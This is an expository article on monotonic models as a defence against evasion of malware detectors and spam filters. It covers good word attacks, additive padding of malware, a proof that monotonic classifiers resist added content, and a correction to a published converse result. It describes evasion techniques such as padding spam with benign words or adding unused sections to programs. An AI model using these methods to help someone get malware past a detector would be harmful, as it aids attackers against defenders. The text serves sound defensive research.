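# Monotonic models and adversarial manipulation: what monotonicity constraints guarantee and where they fail

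## What a monotonic model is and why defenders use one

A monotonic model is a model whose output never falls when certain inputs rise and the other inputs stay fixed. For example, a model of house prices is monotonic in floor area if increasing the floor area, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the predicted price. In the 1990s, machine-learning researchers built this property into models for finance and medicine so that they could combine what they already knew with what the models learned from data. Security researchers later adopted it to counter people who write malware and spam, who often get past a detector by padding harmful content with harmless-looking content. Padding doesn't help them if the detector's output cannot fall as content is added.

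### How a learned detector reaches a verdict

Developers train a detector on examples already labelled malicious or benign. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) divides the trained detector into a feature map φ and a classifier f. The feature map turns a file, message or program into a list of numbers, called features, and the classifier turns that list into a single number, the score. The detector flags an input P as malicious when its score is at or above a fixed threshold τ, or f(φ(P)) ≥ τ.

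Some features are counts, such as the number of sections (blocks of code or data) in a Windows program file. Others are yes-or-no facts written as 1 or 0, such as whether an email contains a certain word or a program imports a certain function from a system library.

The simplest classifier is linear. It gives each feature a weight and scores a program by adding the weights of the features present. For example, an invented malware detector has four yes-or-no features and a threshold of 2. Recording keystrokes has a weight of +3 and deleting backups +2. Installer text has a weight of −2 and help pages −1.5, because both are more common in legitimate software than in malware. A malicious program that records keystrokes and deletes backups scores 5, so the detector flags it.

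Negative weights like these arise from ordinary statistics. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), write out the score of a naive Bayes filter, then the most popular kind of spam filter, as

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

where each term of the sum is the weight of one feature xᵢ. A word that turns up in 1% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail adds log(1/4), or about −1.4. The evidence is sound as long as nobody chooses words with the filter in mind.

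At a given threshold, a detector's detection rate is the share of malicious inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. A lower threshold tends to raise both, so a fair comparison of detectors holds one fixed. Lowd and Meek fixed the false positive rate at 10%, a high figure that partly reflects users mislabelling their own mail.

F1 and AUC each summarise a detector's performance in one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of flags that are correct: 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate). In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained a spam filter on a public collection of email that caught 99.3% of spam with a precision of 97.4%, which gives an F1 of 0.983. AUC needs no threshold and is the share of all pairs of one benign and one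 malicious input in which the malicious input gets the higher score. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. In *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) trained the detectors they built at the antivirus company Kaspersky to maximise a close approximation of AUC.

As detectors usually report them, all these figures describe inputs that nobody has altered in response to the detector.

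### Changing a file and changing its features

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input so that a trained detector classifies it as benign, while the input still does its harm. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes evasion, which targets a model already in use, from poisoning, which interferes with a model's training. NIST also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, while a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Any claim that a detector resists evasion needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker can make.

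*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes feature-space attacks, which make those changes to the list of numbers, from problem-space attacks, which make them to the real object. With images the gap is small, since anyone who can compute new pixel values can save them as a picture. With software there is no general way to turn a list of features back into a program, because many different programs can share one list and some lists correspond to no working program. It is easy to change "records keystrokes" from 1 to 0 in the list, but making that change in a real keylogger means disguising the keystroke recorder or removing it, and removing it makes the program useless to its owner.

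Editing a real program can also add features the attacker didn't intend. Code copied from a benign app to add one benign-looking feature brings in others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. They set four conditions for a realistic attack: the attacker must be able to make the change, the program must keep its behaviour, the program must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive routine clean-up such as the removal of unused code. A feature-space attack, which changes only the list of numbers given to the model, can ignore most of these conditions, so its success may overstate the danger to the deployed detector.

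### The good word attack

Monotonic detectors address a weakness that was discovered in spam filtering. Spammers noticed that filters counted words typical of legitimate email as evidence that a message was legitimate, so they began adding those words to their spam. Lowd and Meek named this the good word attack and measured how well it worked against two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (a form of logistic regression), which they trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users.

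They rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. Any set of added words whose weights summed to −1 would then get half of the blocked spam past the filter. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them that they had become, on average, a sign of spam. With better word lists, still chosen without feedback from the filter, attackers needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. Attackers who could send test messages needed only 29 and 9 words, respectively, though finding them took more than 60,000 queries on average.

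The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on unaltered mail, but it was much easier to defeat once the attacker could send test messages. Its most negative weight was −0.63, so adding a single word could lower the median spam's score by nearly two thirds of the amount needed to pass the filter. The most negative weight for naive Bayes was −0.13.

Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective remedy. In their most damaging test, the attack cut the spam blocked by naive Bayes by 87% and by maximum entropy by more than 99%. Retraining on attacked messages brought both filters back to roughly their earlier level. This defense depends on retraining faster than spammers find new words, which Lowd and Meek could only "assume (and hope!)" would happen.

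Twenty years later, attackers still hide harmless text in malicious email to make it look safer to automated filters. Underhill (2026), in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*, reports that the security company Barracuda had identified more than one million phishing emails containing large amounts of such text since April 2026. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* also describes hidden irrelevant text as widespread in malicious email.

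Many malware detectors have the same problem as spam filters because they also treat their input as an unordered collection of features. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that the problem extends beyond linear models. The first layer of an ordinary neural network on such features also adds up a contribution from each feature present, so benign additions can cancel malicious evidence that is still in the file.

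### Why attackers prefer to add

Changing an arbitrary byte of a program will probably break it, but adding an unused section to a Windows program usually won't, because the file format allows such sections and the computer never has to run their contents. Fleshman and colleagues compare this to adding pixels outside the cropping box of a photograph, which are stored in the file but never seen. An attack that only adds content is called an additive attack. Additive attacks have also been the common choice in research. A survey that Fleshman and colleagues cite found that 9 out of 10 studies on evading detectors of malicious PDF files used only additions.

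Removing features from malware is harder than adding them. Gimenez and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf tools can add sections automatically, but removing an imported function requires the source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined the features of an existing detector by category and found the same imbalance in many of them. A malware author can import extra functions and never call them, but to drop an import that the malware uses, they must find another way to get the same result. In the paper's words, this is "likely possible but might not be trivial", so a determined attacker could still do it.

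Some features are easier to remove than to add. Anyone can strip the digital signature from a program signed by Microsoft, but a malware author will struggle to get a trusted company's signature onto malware. The incentives are also one-sided, because malware authors want their programs to pass as benign, while hardly anyone gains from having a benign program flagged as malware.

### Monotonicity for one feature, several and some

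For a model with a single feature, monotonicity means that f(a) ≤ f(b) whenever a ≤ b. As the feature increases, the score can rise steeply, gently or in steps, or stay level, but it cannot fall.

When a model has several features, defining monotonicity requires a way to compare whole lists of feature values. In *Monotonic Networks* (1997), Sill says that a list x′ dominates a list x if every number in x′ is at least as large as the number in the same position in x. A model is monotonic in all its features if f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x′ dominates x. This is equivalent to requiring that raising any single feature never lowers the score, because x can be turned into x′ by raising one feature at a time. Many pairs of lists can't be compared this way. For example, if one program only records keystrokes and another only deletes backups, neither program's list dominates the other's, so monotonicity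 doesn't determine which should score higher.

Often the constraint makes sense for only some features. *Monotonicity Hints* (Sill and Abu-Mostafa, 1996) already allowed for functions that are monotonic in "some or all" of their inputs. Monotonicity in only some inputs is usually called partial monotonicity. It requires that f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever the constrained features in x′ are at least as high as in x and all the unconstrained features are equal. If an unconstrained feature also changes, the score can rise or fall. In a security setting, this is dangerous if the attacker can change that feature and harmless otherwise.

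The designer also has to choose a direction for each constrained feature. An attacker can remove a signature more easily than obtain a trusted one, so the feature should be "has no trusted signature", with 1 for yes. Stripping a signature then raises the feature, so a monotonic score cannot fall. A genuine signature can still count in a program's favour, but the detector has to give up benign evidence that an attacker can easily produce.

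### From prior knowledge to defence

None of the early work on monotonic models considered attackers. *Monotonicity Hints* presents these models as a neglected middle ground between linear models, which make very strong assumptions, and neural networks, which assume very little because they can fit almost any smooth function. Sill and Abu-Mostafa tried the idea on credit card applications and a medical diagnosis problem, and performance improved on both. Their method only encouraged monotonicity, by penalising violations during training. Sill's *Monotonic Networks* guaranteed it by restricting the signs of the network's weights for each input variable.

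Sill tested monotonic networks by predicting corporate bond ratings from ten financial ratios, using 196 examples. It seems reasonable that a more profitable firm should not get a worse rating, all else equal. Averaged over 200 random splits of the data, the linear model had a test error of 4.09. Ordinary neural networks fitted the training data closely but did worse than the linear model on new bonds, with errors from 4.22 to 5.57. When Sill stopped their training early to limit overfitting, their error was about 3.8. The monotonic networks had errors from 3.43 to 3.71. With so little data, the constraint kept the networks from fitting chance patterns in the sample. Daniels and Feelders, in *Combining domain knowledge and data for house price modelling*, later called monotonicity "a very common form of prior knowledge" in economic decision problems.

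In 2018, Incer and colleagues, Fleshman and colleagues, and Chistyakov and colleagues each applied the constraint to malware detection, but for a different reason than Sill's. Sill imposed monotonicity because he believed that bond ratings really are monotonic. Help pages really are more common in legitimate software, so a detector that ignores them loses real information and usually some accuracy. The reason to ignore them is that attackers can fake them. Chistyakov and colleagues call a feature "benign" for a model if its presence moves the prediction toward benign, and argue that a malware detector should have no such features. If starting a process from a standard directory lowers the score, malware can start several from there without changing the rest of its behavior.

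The invented detector from earlier illustrates both the attack and the repair. An attacker takes the malware that scored 5 and adds installer text and help pages without changing the harmful parts.

| Program | Original weights | Negative weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Records keystrokes, deletes backups | 3 + 2 = 5, flagged | 3 + 2 = 5, flagged |
| The same, with installer text and help pages | 3 + 2 − 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, missed | 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 5, flagged |

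The detector now has no negative weights, so it is monotonic in all four features, and adding text cannot bring the score below 5. Gimenez and colleagues prove the general result for any monotonic classifier with a suitable feature map. However, the repair also causes the detector to flag a legitimate backup tool that deletes old backups, because the tool now scores 2 no matter how good its help pages are.

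Fleshman and colleagues ran essentially the same experiment on real email, using two public collections from 2006 and 2007. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter, a harsher test than any of Lowd and Meek's. Against ordinary linear filters, adding seven words got every spam message in the 2006 collection through, and four words were enough for the 2007 collection. They then trained new filters without negative weights. Words typical of legitimate mail could still affect the threshold during training, but each ended up with a weight of exactly zero. The good word attack never succeeded against these filters, and a spammer would have to remove words that indicate spam to get a message through.

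## The guarantee against added content, premise by premise

Fleshman and colleagues never got a padded spam message past their monotonic filters, and a better word list would not have helped. Padding fails for a logical reason, which Gimenez and colleagues state as a short proposition about programs, features and scores. The proposition rests on four premises, and any attack that gets past a monotonic detector must violate at least one of them.

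### What an attacker can reach

The proposition starts from the threat model. Let M be the set of changes an attacker can make to a program without stopping it from working, such as adding an unused section or importing a function that the program never calls. Gimenez and colleagues then define an ordering of programs, written here as

P ⪯ P′

which means that the attacker can turn program P into program P′ using changes from M. P′ is then within reach of P.

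The attacker can reach every program from itself by changing nothing. If they can get from P to P′ and from P′ to P″, they can also get from P to P″ by making both sets of changes in turn. These two properties make reachability a preorder. For many pairs of programs, the attacker can't reach either one from the other, just as many pairs of feature lists can't be compared. Some pairs can be reached in both directions, since an attacker who can rename a section can also rename it back.

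A detector with feature map φ, classifier f and threshold τ is robust for M if, whenever P ⪯ P′,

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

A flagged program stays flagged whatever the attacker does to it within M. The definition sets no condition on programs the detector misses, and it allows a flagged program's score to change as long as it stays at or above the threshold.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how realistic M is, but M cannot include every possible change. If attackers could turn any program into any other, a robust detector would have to flag either every program or none.

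### The proof

Proposition 1 states that a detector is robust for M if two conditions hold:

- The feature map is monotonic, so P ⪯ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′). No feature is lower in P′ than in P.
- The classifier is monotonic, so x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Gimenez and colleagues call the result straightforward and leave out the proof, which fits on one line. Take any program P that the detector flags and any P′ within the attacker's reach. Then

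τ ≤ f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)).

The left inequality holds because the detector flags P. The right one holds because the attacker's changes cannot lower any feature, and the classifier's score cannot fall when no feature falls. P′ therefore scores at least τ, so the detector flags it too.

In the invented detector with four yes-or-no features, the malware records keystrokes and deletes backups but has no installer text or help pages, so its feature list is (1, 1, 0, 0). An attacker who can only add content can turn a 0 into a 1 but not a 1 into a 0. That leaves four lists within reach:

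| Feature list after the attack | Original weights (3, 2, −2, −1.5) | Repaired weights (3, 2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0), nothing added | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0), installer text added | 3 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1), help pages added | 3.5 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1), both added | 1.5 | 5 |

With a threshold of 2, the original detector misses the malware in the last row. Both detectors use the same monotonic feature map, but the original classifier has negative weights, so the right-hand inequality in the proof fails.

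Nobody could write out such a table for a real detector, because an attacker could add too many combinations of features. Herzog and colleagues, for example, gave most of the detectors they compared 10,000 yes-or-no features. The proof makes it unnecessary to check every combination, because it shows that no change within M can lower the malware's score.

The same argument works for other orderings. Chistyakov and colleagues classify programs by their execution logs, which list what a program does as it runs. A log only grows, so P ⪯ P′ can mean that P′ is the log P with more lines at the end. New lines then can't lower the estimated probability that the program is malicious. A detector on a user's machine can therefore stop a program as soon as its score crosses the threshold, because later actions couldn't reverse the verdict.

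### Four premises and how each can fail

For a particular attack on a particular detector, the proof needs four things to be true:

1. The detector flags the malicious input before the attacker changes it.
2. The attacker can make only the changes in the threat model.
3. The feature map turns each of those changes into a rise or no change in every constrained feature.
4. The score never falls when those features rise.

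Premise 1 fails for any malware the detector never caught. The invented detector has no feature for stealing saved passwords, so a program that does only that scores 0 and passes without any attack. Even a detector that gives every program a score of 0 is monotonic, and no attack can turn its detections benign because it never flags anything.

An attack success rate of zero means little without a detection rate beside it, because the guarantee covers only malware that the detector already catches. Incer and colleagues' monotonic detector caught 62% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, so the other 38% could evade it unaltered. Herzog and colleagues trained a neural network with only non-negative weights, and none of their five attacks evaded it, but its F1 score on unaltered Android apps was 0.131.

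Premise 1 also has to hold for the version of the detector in use. After retraining, unmodified malware that the old classifier flagged may score below the new one's threshold. An attacker who can corrupt the training data can exploit this, since a model trained on bad data may miss malware from the start even though it is still monotonic. Incer and colleagues assume that attackers cannot corrupt the training data.

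Premise 2 is a claim about attackers, so no property of the model can make it true. Incer and colleagues claim protection only against admissible changes, meaning those that are easy to make and do not risk breaking the malware. They say they aim to raise the attacker's costs, hopefully enough to make attacks unprofitable. Herzog and colleagues require every feature of the original app to survive in the altered one. They accept that attackers can remove or disguise features in practice, but exclude such attacks. Fleshman and colleagues also exclude packing, in which the author compresses or encrypts a program so that its real content appears only when it runs. For a detector that reads the file without running it, packing both adds content and removes evidence.

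*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) provides some evidence on what happens when attackers do more than add content. It compares monotonic classifiers with models trained to withstand specific insertions and deletions, using 3,461 malicious PDF files. The monotonic classifiers provably still detected a larger share of the files after the insertions, but models trained against both insertions and deletions held up better against unrestricted attackers.

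Premise 3 is about the software that extracts the features, and defenders can check it one kind of change at a time. If no single change in M can lower a feature in any program, then no sequence of changes can either. Incer and colleagues did this kind of check by hand on an existing set of yes-or-no features. They kept features that an attacker cannot easily change, or can easily change in only one direction. They dropped those that an attacker can switch on and off at will, such as the names of mutexes, which some malware uses to avoid infecting the same machine twice. They kept all or part of 8 of the 13 feature categories.

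If an attacker can change P into P′ and reverse the change, premise 3 requires both φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) and φ(P′) ≤ φ(P), so every constrained feature must be the same in both programs. For example, a Windows program can import a function either statically, through a list in the file, or dynamically, while it runs, and malware authors can easily replace a static import with a dynamic import of the same function. With separate features for the two kinds of import, each swap would raise one feature and lower the other. Incer and colleagues merged the two into a single feature, which the swap leaves unchanged.

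Proportions break premise 3 even if the attacker only adds content. Suppose the invented detector recorded the share of a program's functions that record keystrokes, rather than whether any function does so. Malware with 2 such functions out of 20 has a share of 10%. If its author adds 180 harmless functions, the share falls to 1%. A classifier can be monotonic in that share and still miss the malware. Gimenez and colleagues warn against histograms because adding other characters reduces the proportion of any one character.

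If the model is only partially monotonic, premise 3 also requires that the attacker leave every unconstrained feature unchanged.

Premise 4 is purely mathematical because it concerns only the classifier. A linear classifier meets it if none of its weights is negative. For more complex models, adding features to any feature list must never lower the score, even if the list is unlike anything in the training data, because attackers can build strange programs. When Herzog and colleagues required non-negative weights only in the last layer of a neural network, their white-box attack still succeeded 100% of the time, because added features could lower the numbers that reached that layer.

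### No limit on size, tries or knowledge

Guarantees against evasion usually cover only small changes to a given input. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) call the standard form local robustness. The developer proves that every input within a small distance ε of an input x gets the same verdict as x. Training tries to make this true for most inputs, and the developer reports the share of test inputs for which it holds. That share is informative only if future inputs resemble the test set, but malware changes over time, and attackers may deliberately pick inputs for which the property fails.

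Chen and colleagues therefore look for global robustness properties, which hold for all inputs, and the first they list is monotonicity. Neither its definition nor the proof of Proposition 1 involves a distance, so the guarantee holds whether the added content doubles a file's size or multiplies it by a thousand. Fleshman and colleagues let their simulated attacker keep appending bytes until more made no difference to the evasion rate. By contrast, Herzog and colleagues point out that guarantees based on randomised smoothing, which combines a detector's verdicts on many randomly altered copies of a file, cover edits only up to a bounded size.

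The number of tries an attacker gets doesn't matter either. Test messages helped Lowd and Meek's attackers only because some words lowered the score. Herzog and colleagues tested a similar attack, which adds pieces of code from benign apps one at a time and keeps a piece only if the detector's score drops. A monotonic detector's score never drops when code is added, so the attack never keeps anything.

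Knowing the model doesn't help the attacker either. Incer et al. and Fleshman et al. both assume an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. An attacker who knows the weights can normally find the addition that lowers the score most, but here no addition lowers it at all. The weights are still useful to an attacker who is prepared to break premise 2, who can use them to find which piece of evidence is most worth removing.

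Herzog and colleagues tested attacks on both ordinary and monotonic detectors. The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of benign code to each malicious app, chosen from a library of 33,280. The white-box attack succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against every existing detector without the monotonicity constraint except one, where it succeeded 64.4% of the time. All five attacks had a success rate of zero against the monotonic detectors.

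This experiment stopped at 100 pieces of code, while the proof covers any number. The experiment is still worth running because it can expose a programming error, or a feature whose value falls when the designer thought it couldn't. But a perfect test score is not a guarantee. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks, each with a 60-second time limit, on 200 malware samples, using features they had chosen because they are hard to manipulate. None of the attacks evaded the monotonic models or an ordinary neural network. No theorem protects the ordinary network, so another attack might evade it.

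### Does every robust detector have to be monotonic?

Proposition 1 shows that monotonicity is enough for robustness. Gimenez and colleagues also claim the converse, that every robust detector is in effect a monotonic one. If this were true in a useful sense, designers could restrict themselves to monotonic models without giving up any robust detector.

Proposition 2 states the claim formally. If f is robust for M, then there are two functions g and h such that

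f(φ(P)) = f(h(g(φ(P)))) for every program P

and the combined function f∘h, which applies h and then f, is monotonic. The function g rewrites the original features as new ones, and f∘h acts as a monotonic classifier on the new features. The rewritten detector gives every program the same score as before.

To prove this, Gimenez and colleagues rank all feature lists by their scores. They choose g so that lists with higher scores get higher new features and lists with equal scores get the same ones. The function h turns new features back into a list that g maps to them, which must have the same score as the original list. So applying f∘h to the new features gives each list its original score, and f∘h is monotonic because higher new features correspond to higher scores.

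The proof's remaining step is the claim that, because the detector is robust, the attacker's changes can never move a program down the ranking. This is wrong because the definition of robustness only requires flagged programs to stay flagged. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an attacker's additions lower the score of some malware from 0.9 to 0.8. The malware moves down the ranking but is still flagged, so the detector can still be robust.

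| Score before and after the attack | Verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 | Compatible with robustness? | Compatible with a score that never falls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, then 0.9 | flagged, flagged | yes | yes |
| 0.9, then 0.8 | flagged, flagged | yes | no |
| 0.3, then 0.2 | missed, missed | yes | no |
| 0.9, then 0.4 | flagged, missed | no | no |

The error does not make Proposition 2 false. It makes it nearly empty, because the rest of the proof never uses robustness, and so the decomposition exists for any classifier at all. The simplest version uses the score itself as the only new feature, and the new classifier just returns that number. (To keep the original number of features, one can repeat the score as often as needed.)

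The invented detector with negative weights shows how little this achieves. Its new feature is 5 for the original malware and 1.5 after the attacker adds installer text and help pages. A classifier that returns this number unchanged is monotonic, but the padding works as well as it did before. The rewriting has only moved the weakness from the classifier to the feature map, so premise 3 now fails instead of premise 4.

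What designers need is for the new features to rise, or at least not fall, under the attacker's changes:

P ⪯ P′ implies g(φ(P)) ≤ g(φ(P′)).

The faulty step was meant to establish this condition, and we can still establish it by using the detector's yes-or-no decision instead of its score. Let d(P) be 1 if the detector flags P and 0 if it doesn't. d can fall only from 1 to 0, which is exactly what robustness forbids when P ⪯ P′. So a detector is robust for M if and only if d never falls under the changes in M. If d is the only new feature and the classifier returns it unchanged, premises 3 and 4 both hold.

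The corrected converse is therefore that every robust detector gives the same verdicts as some monotonic classifier with a monotonic feature map. That classifier doesn't preserve the detector's scores, so it can't rank flagged programs by how suspicious they are. The result also doesn't show how to build a robust detector, because the new feature is the verdict of one that must already exist. Useful rewritings combine features in ways a designer can find in advance, as Incer and colleagues did when they merged static and dynamic imports. Gimenez and colleagues use Proposition 2 to motivate ERDALT, a framework that tries to learn such combinations from examples of attacks.

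### A monotonic score and a monotonic decision

The gap arises when the classifier outputs a number and the detector compares it with a threshold, as nearly all learned detectors do. It doesn't arise in Incer and colleagues' original statement of the guarantee, because they define the classifier as a function that outputs only 0 or 1, so the score and the decision are the same.

It has already led to an overstatement in later work. In their introduction, Herzog and colleagues credit Gimenez and his co-authors with showing that a score that never falls is "both sufficient and necessary" for robustness to additive attacks. Proposition 1 shows that it is sufficient, but the fall from 0.9 to 0.8 shows that it isn't necessary at a fixed threshold. Later in the paper, Herzog and colleagues correctly say that robustness requires additions to preserve a malicious decision, and that their own detector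 has the "stronger property" that additions cannot lower the score.

The detector does need the stronger property if it must be robust at every possible threshold. Suppose an attacker's change lowers a score from a to b. At any threshold above b and no higher than a, the detector flags the original program but misses the changed one. In the example, a threshold of 0.85 would let the malware through. If the score never falls, no such threshold exists. People who run detectors adjust thresholds to control false alarms. After each adjustment, a monotonic score still guarantees robustness for any malware flagged at the new threshold, but if only the decision is monotonic, someone has to establish the guarantee again.

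A designer may still want a guarantee that covers only decisions. Chen and colleagues propose one for low-cost features, which an attacker can easily set to any value. For example, an attacker can rename a hash function in the code of a website that secretly mines cryptocurrency on its visitors' computers. Under their high-confidence property, if the classifier rates an input as malicious with a probability of at least, say, 0.98, then no change to the low-cost features can make the verdict benign, although the score may fall. Unlike monotonicity, this property covers changes in both directions. It also lets low-cost features influence borderline cases, where they improve accuracy in the absence of attacks. However, it doesn't prevent evasion by malware that the classifier flags with less confidence.

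A related result concerns detectors that are not robust to begin with. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) studies people who withhold some of their data to get a favourable label from a classifier. Any classifier in this setting is equivalent to a truthful one, which gives people no reason to withhold anything. This equivalence, known as the revelation principle, holds because withholding is transitive, as is the ordering of programs. If withholding data can turn one record into a second, and the second into a third, it can also turn the first directly into the third.

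Applied to malware, the construction takes any detector and builds a second one that flags a program only if the first would flag everything an attacker could turn it into, including the unchanged program. The second detector is robust because, if an attacker can turn P into P′, anything they can make from P′ they can also make from P, so a detector that flags P must also flag P′. It catches exactly the malware that the first detector would catch if every attacker chose the best available modification. It also flags no benign program that the first wouldn't, since the first must flag the unchanged program too. Against such attackers, requiring robustness therefore neither lowers detection nor adds false positives.

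For the invented detector with its original weights, the second detector flags nothing, because additions can lower even the highest possible score, 5, to 1.5, which is below the threshold of 2. The original detector therefore catches nothing against an attacker who pads well, while the repaired one still catches any program that records keystrokes or deletes backups. Building the second version of a real detector this way would mean searching, for each program it examines, every version an attacker could make by adding content. A monotonic classifier with a monotonic feature map doesn't need this search, because the program's current score is already the lowest the attacker can reach.

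## How monotonicity differs from stability under small changes

Researchers usually call a model robust if small changes to an input leave its output nearly the same. The standard example of a failure is a photograph that an image classifier mislabels after someone changes its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Monotonicity limits the direction in which the output can move but not how far, so a monotonic model may or may not be robust in this sense.

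### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound states exactly how stable a function is. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs. The constant depends on how we measure distance. The 1-norm adds up the changes to all the features, while the maximum norm takes only the largest change.

If a detector gives an input the score s and its threshold is τ, the input stays flagged after any change of size (s − τ)/L or less. For example, the repaired version of the invented malware detector has weights of 3, 2, 0 and 0. Switching one yes-or-no feature is a change of size 1 in the 1-norm and moves the score by at most 3, so L = 3. The malware that scores 5 is 3 above the threshold of 2, so it stays flagged if its author switches any one feature. The bound doesn't cover switching two features, which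 is a change of size 2, and removing both malicious features lowers the score to 0.

A monotonic function need not have a Lipschitz constant. A score that is 0 when x is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise never falls as x rises, but moving x from 0.499 to 0.5 changes the score from 0 to 1. Decision trees behave like this because they compare each feature with a cut-off.

A function with a small Lipschitz constant need not be monotonic either. The wave 0.1 · sin(x) never changes by more than a tenth of the change in x, but it falls by 0.2 from each peak to the next trough. This kind of stability gives little protection against padding, because an attacker who can add without limit can accumulate many small effects. If each harmless line lowers a score by 0.001, 5,000 lines lower it by 5. Lowd and Meek's attackers beat the naive Bayes spam filter by adding many words that each had little effect.

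### When features can fall by a limited amount

Monotonicity also helps when features can fall, if there is a known limit on how far. Suppose measurement error or an attacker's edits can move each feature by at most e in either direction. If the score never decreases when a feature rises, the worst case is the input with every feature lowered by e, because every other input within the limits has features at least as high. The developer can therefore find the lowest possible score by evaluating the model once, on that input.

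For a score of 2a + b and an input of (0.6, 0.4), the original score is 1.6. With a threshold of 1.2, the check gives:

| Largest change e | Lowest corner | Score there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.5, 0.3) | 1.3 | passes: no change within the limits evades |
| 0.15 | (0.45, 0.25) | 1.15 | fails: this change evades |

Lowering both features by e costs 3e, so the input is safe as long as e is no more than 0.4/3, or about 0.133.

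For this linear score, a Lipschitz bound gives the same answer, since L = 3 in the maximum norm. The two methods differ when the score is steep somewhere else. If the slope in a becomes 50 times as steep once a passes 0.9, the Lipschitz constant rises to 101 to cover that stretch, and the bound guarantees safety only up to e = 0.4/101, or about 0.004. The corner check still gives 0.133, because the steep stretch is far from the input's lowest corner.

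Without monotonicity, the worst case could be at any corner of the range or somewhere inside it. Two features give 4 corners, but 100 features give 2¹⁰⁰, and checking all of them still wouldn't cover the interior.

The check needs a separate limit on each feature. If the attacker has a total of 0.1 to divide between a and b, no one input is lowest in both features, so the developer has to compare (0.5, 0.4), which scores 1.4, with (0.6, 0.3), which scores 1.5. The developer also has to search over any features without a monotonicity constraint. A pass applies only to the input the developer tested, whereas the guarantee against added content applies to everything the detector flags. A failure may be a false alarm, because it may be impossible to build a working program with the feature values that failed.

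### Networks with both properties

A network can be monotonic and have a Lipschitz bound at the same time. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start with a network g whose Lipschitz constant in the 1-norm is λ. Raising any one feature of g by a small amount therefore changes its output by at most λ times that amount, up or down. They then add λ times each feature that should be monotonic:

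f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the constrained features)

The slope of g in each feature lies between −λ and λ. The added term raises the slope by λ in each constrained feature, so f can't fall as that feature rises, and its slope there is at most 2λ. The designer can leave any feature unconstrained by omitting it from the sum, in which case its slope stays between −λ and λ.

The construction depends on the 1-norm because the 1-norm limits the slope of g in each feature separately. With ordinary straight-line distance, the squares of the slopes could add up to no more than λ². The network f could then never be flat in two constrained features at the same input, because g would need a slope of −λ in both, and those two squares alone would add up to 2λ².

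Nolte and colleagues limit the slope of g by scaling down the weights in each layer. However, f can be flat only where g falls as steeply as its limit allows. The common ReLU activation makes that steepness hard to reach, because it replaces negative numbers with zero and loses slope wherever it does so. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021), which introduced the method, notes that ReLU networks with their weights limited to λ = 1 can't even fit the function |x|. The method instead uses GroupSort, an activation that sorts the numbers within small groups and so reorders them without shrinking any. With GroupSort and one way of limiting the weights, networks can provably approximate every function that respects the bound. Nolte and colleagues had no such proof for the scheme that trained best in their experiments, although they found no function it couldn't fit.

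Physicists designed the network for the LHCb experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The experiment can store only a small fraction of its collision data and must choose in real time what to keep. The physicists wanted the network to rate a candidate as more interesting the farther the particle travelled before decaying and the greater its sideways momentum. In a simplified test with two features, an ordinary network rejected some of the particles that had travelled farthest. A monotonic model built from decision trees corrected this, but its boundary between accepted and rejected candidates was jagged, which can cause problems in later analysis. The new network's boundary was monotonic and smooth. Both monotonic models accepted a few percent fewer of the wanted particles overall, which the physicists considered worthwhile because acceptance no longer dropped for long-lived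 ones.

Nolte and colleagues also tested the network on six public datasets, none of which involved an attacker. It performed about as well as earlier monotonic models or better. In predicting whether defendants would reoffend, a network with 37 parameters was 69.3% accurate, compared with 68.8% for an earlier method with 23,112 parameters.

### Why non-negative weights make Lipschitz bounds tight

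A Lipschitz bound is useful only if it is close to the network's true Lipschitz constant, which is hard to compute. The usual shortcut is to find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change and multiply these factors. Neacșu (2023), in *Robust Deep Learning Methods Inspired by Signal Processing Algorithms*, calls the resulting bound over-pessimistic.

For example, suppose a network's first layer doubles one signal and halves another, and its second layer halves the first signal and doubles the second. Each layer can stretch a change by a factor of 2, so the shortcut of multiplying the layers' factors gives a bound of 4. But the two layers together leave each signal unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Multiplying the layers' weight matrices before measuring the stretch gives the correct value.

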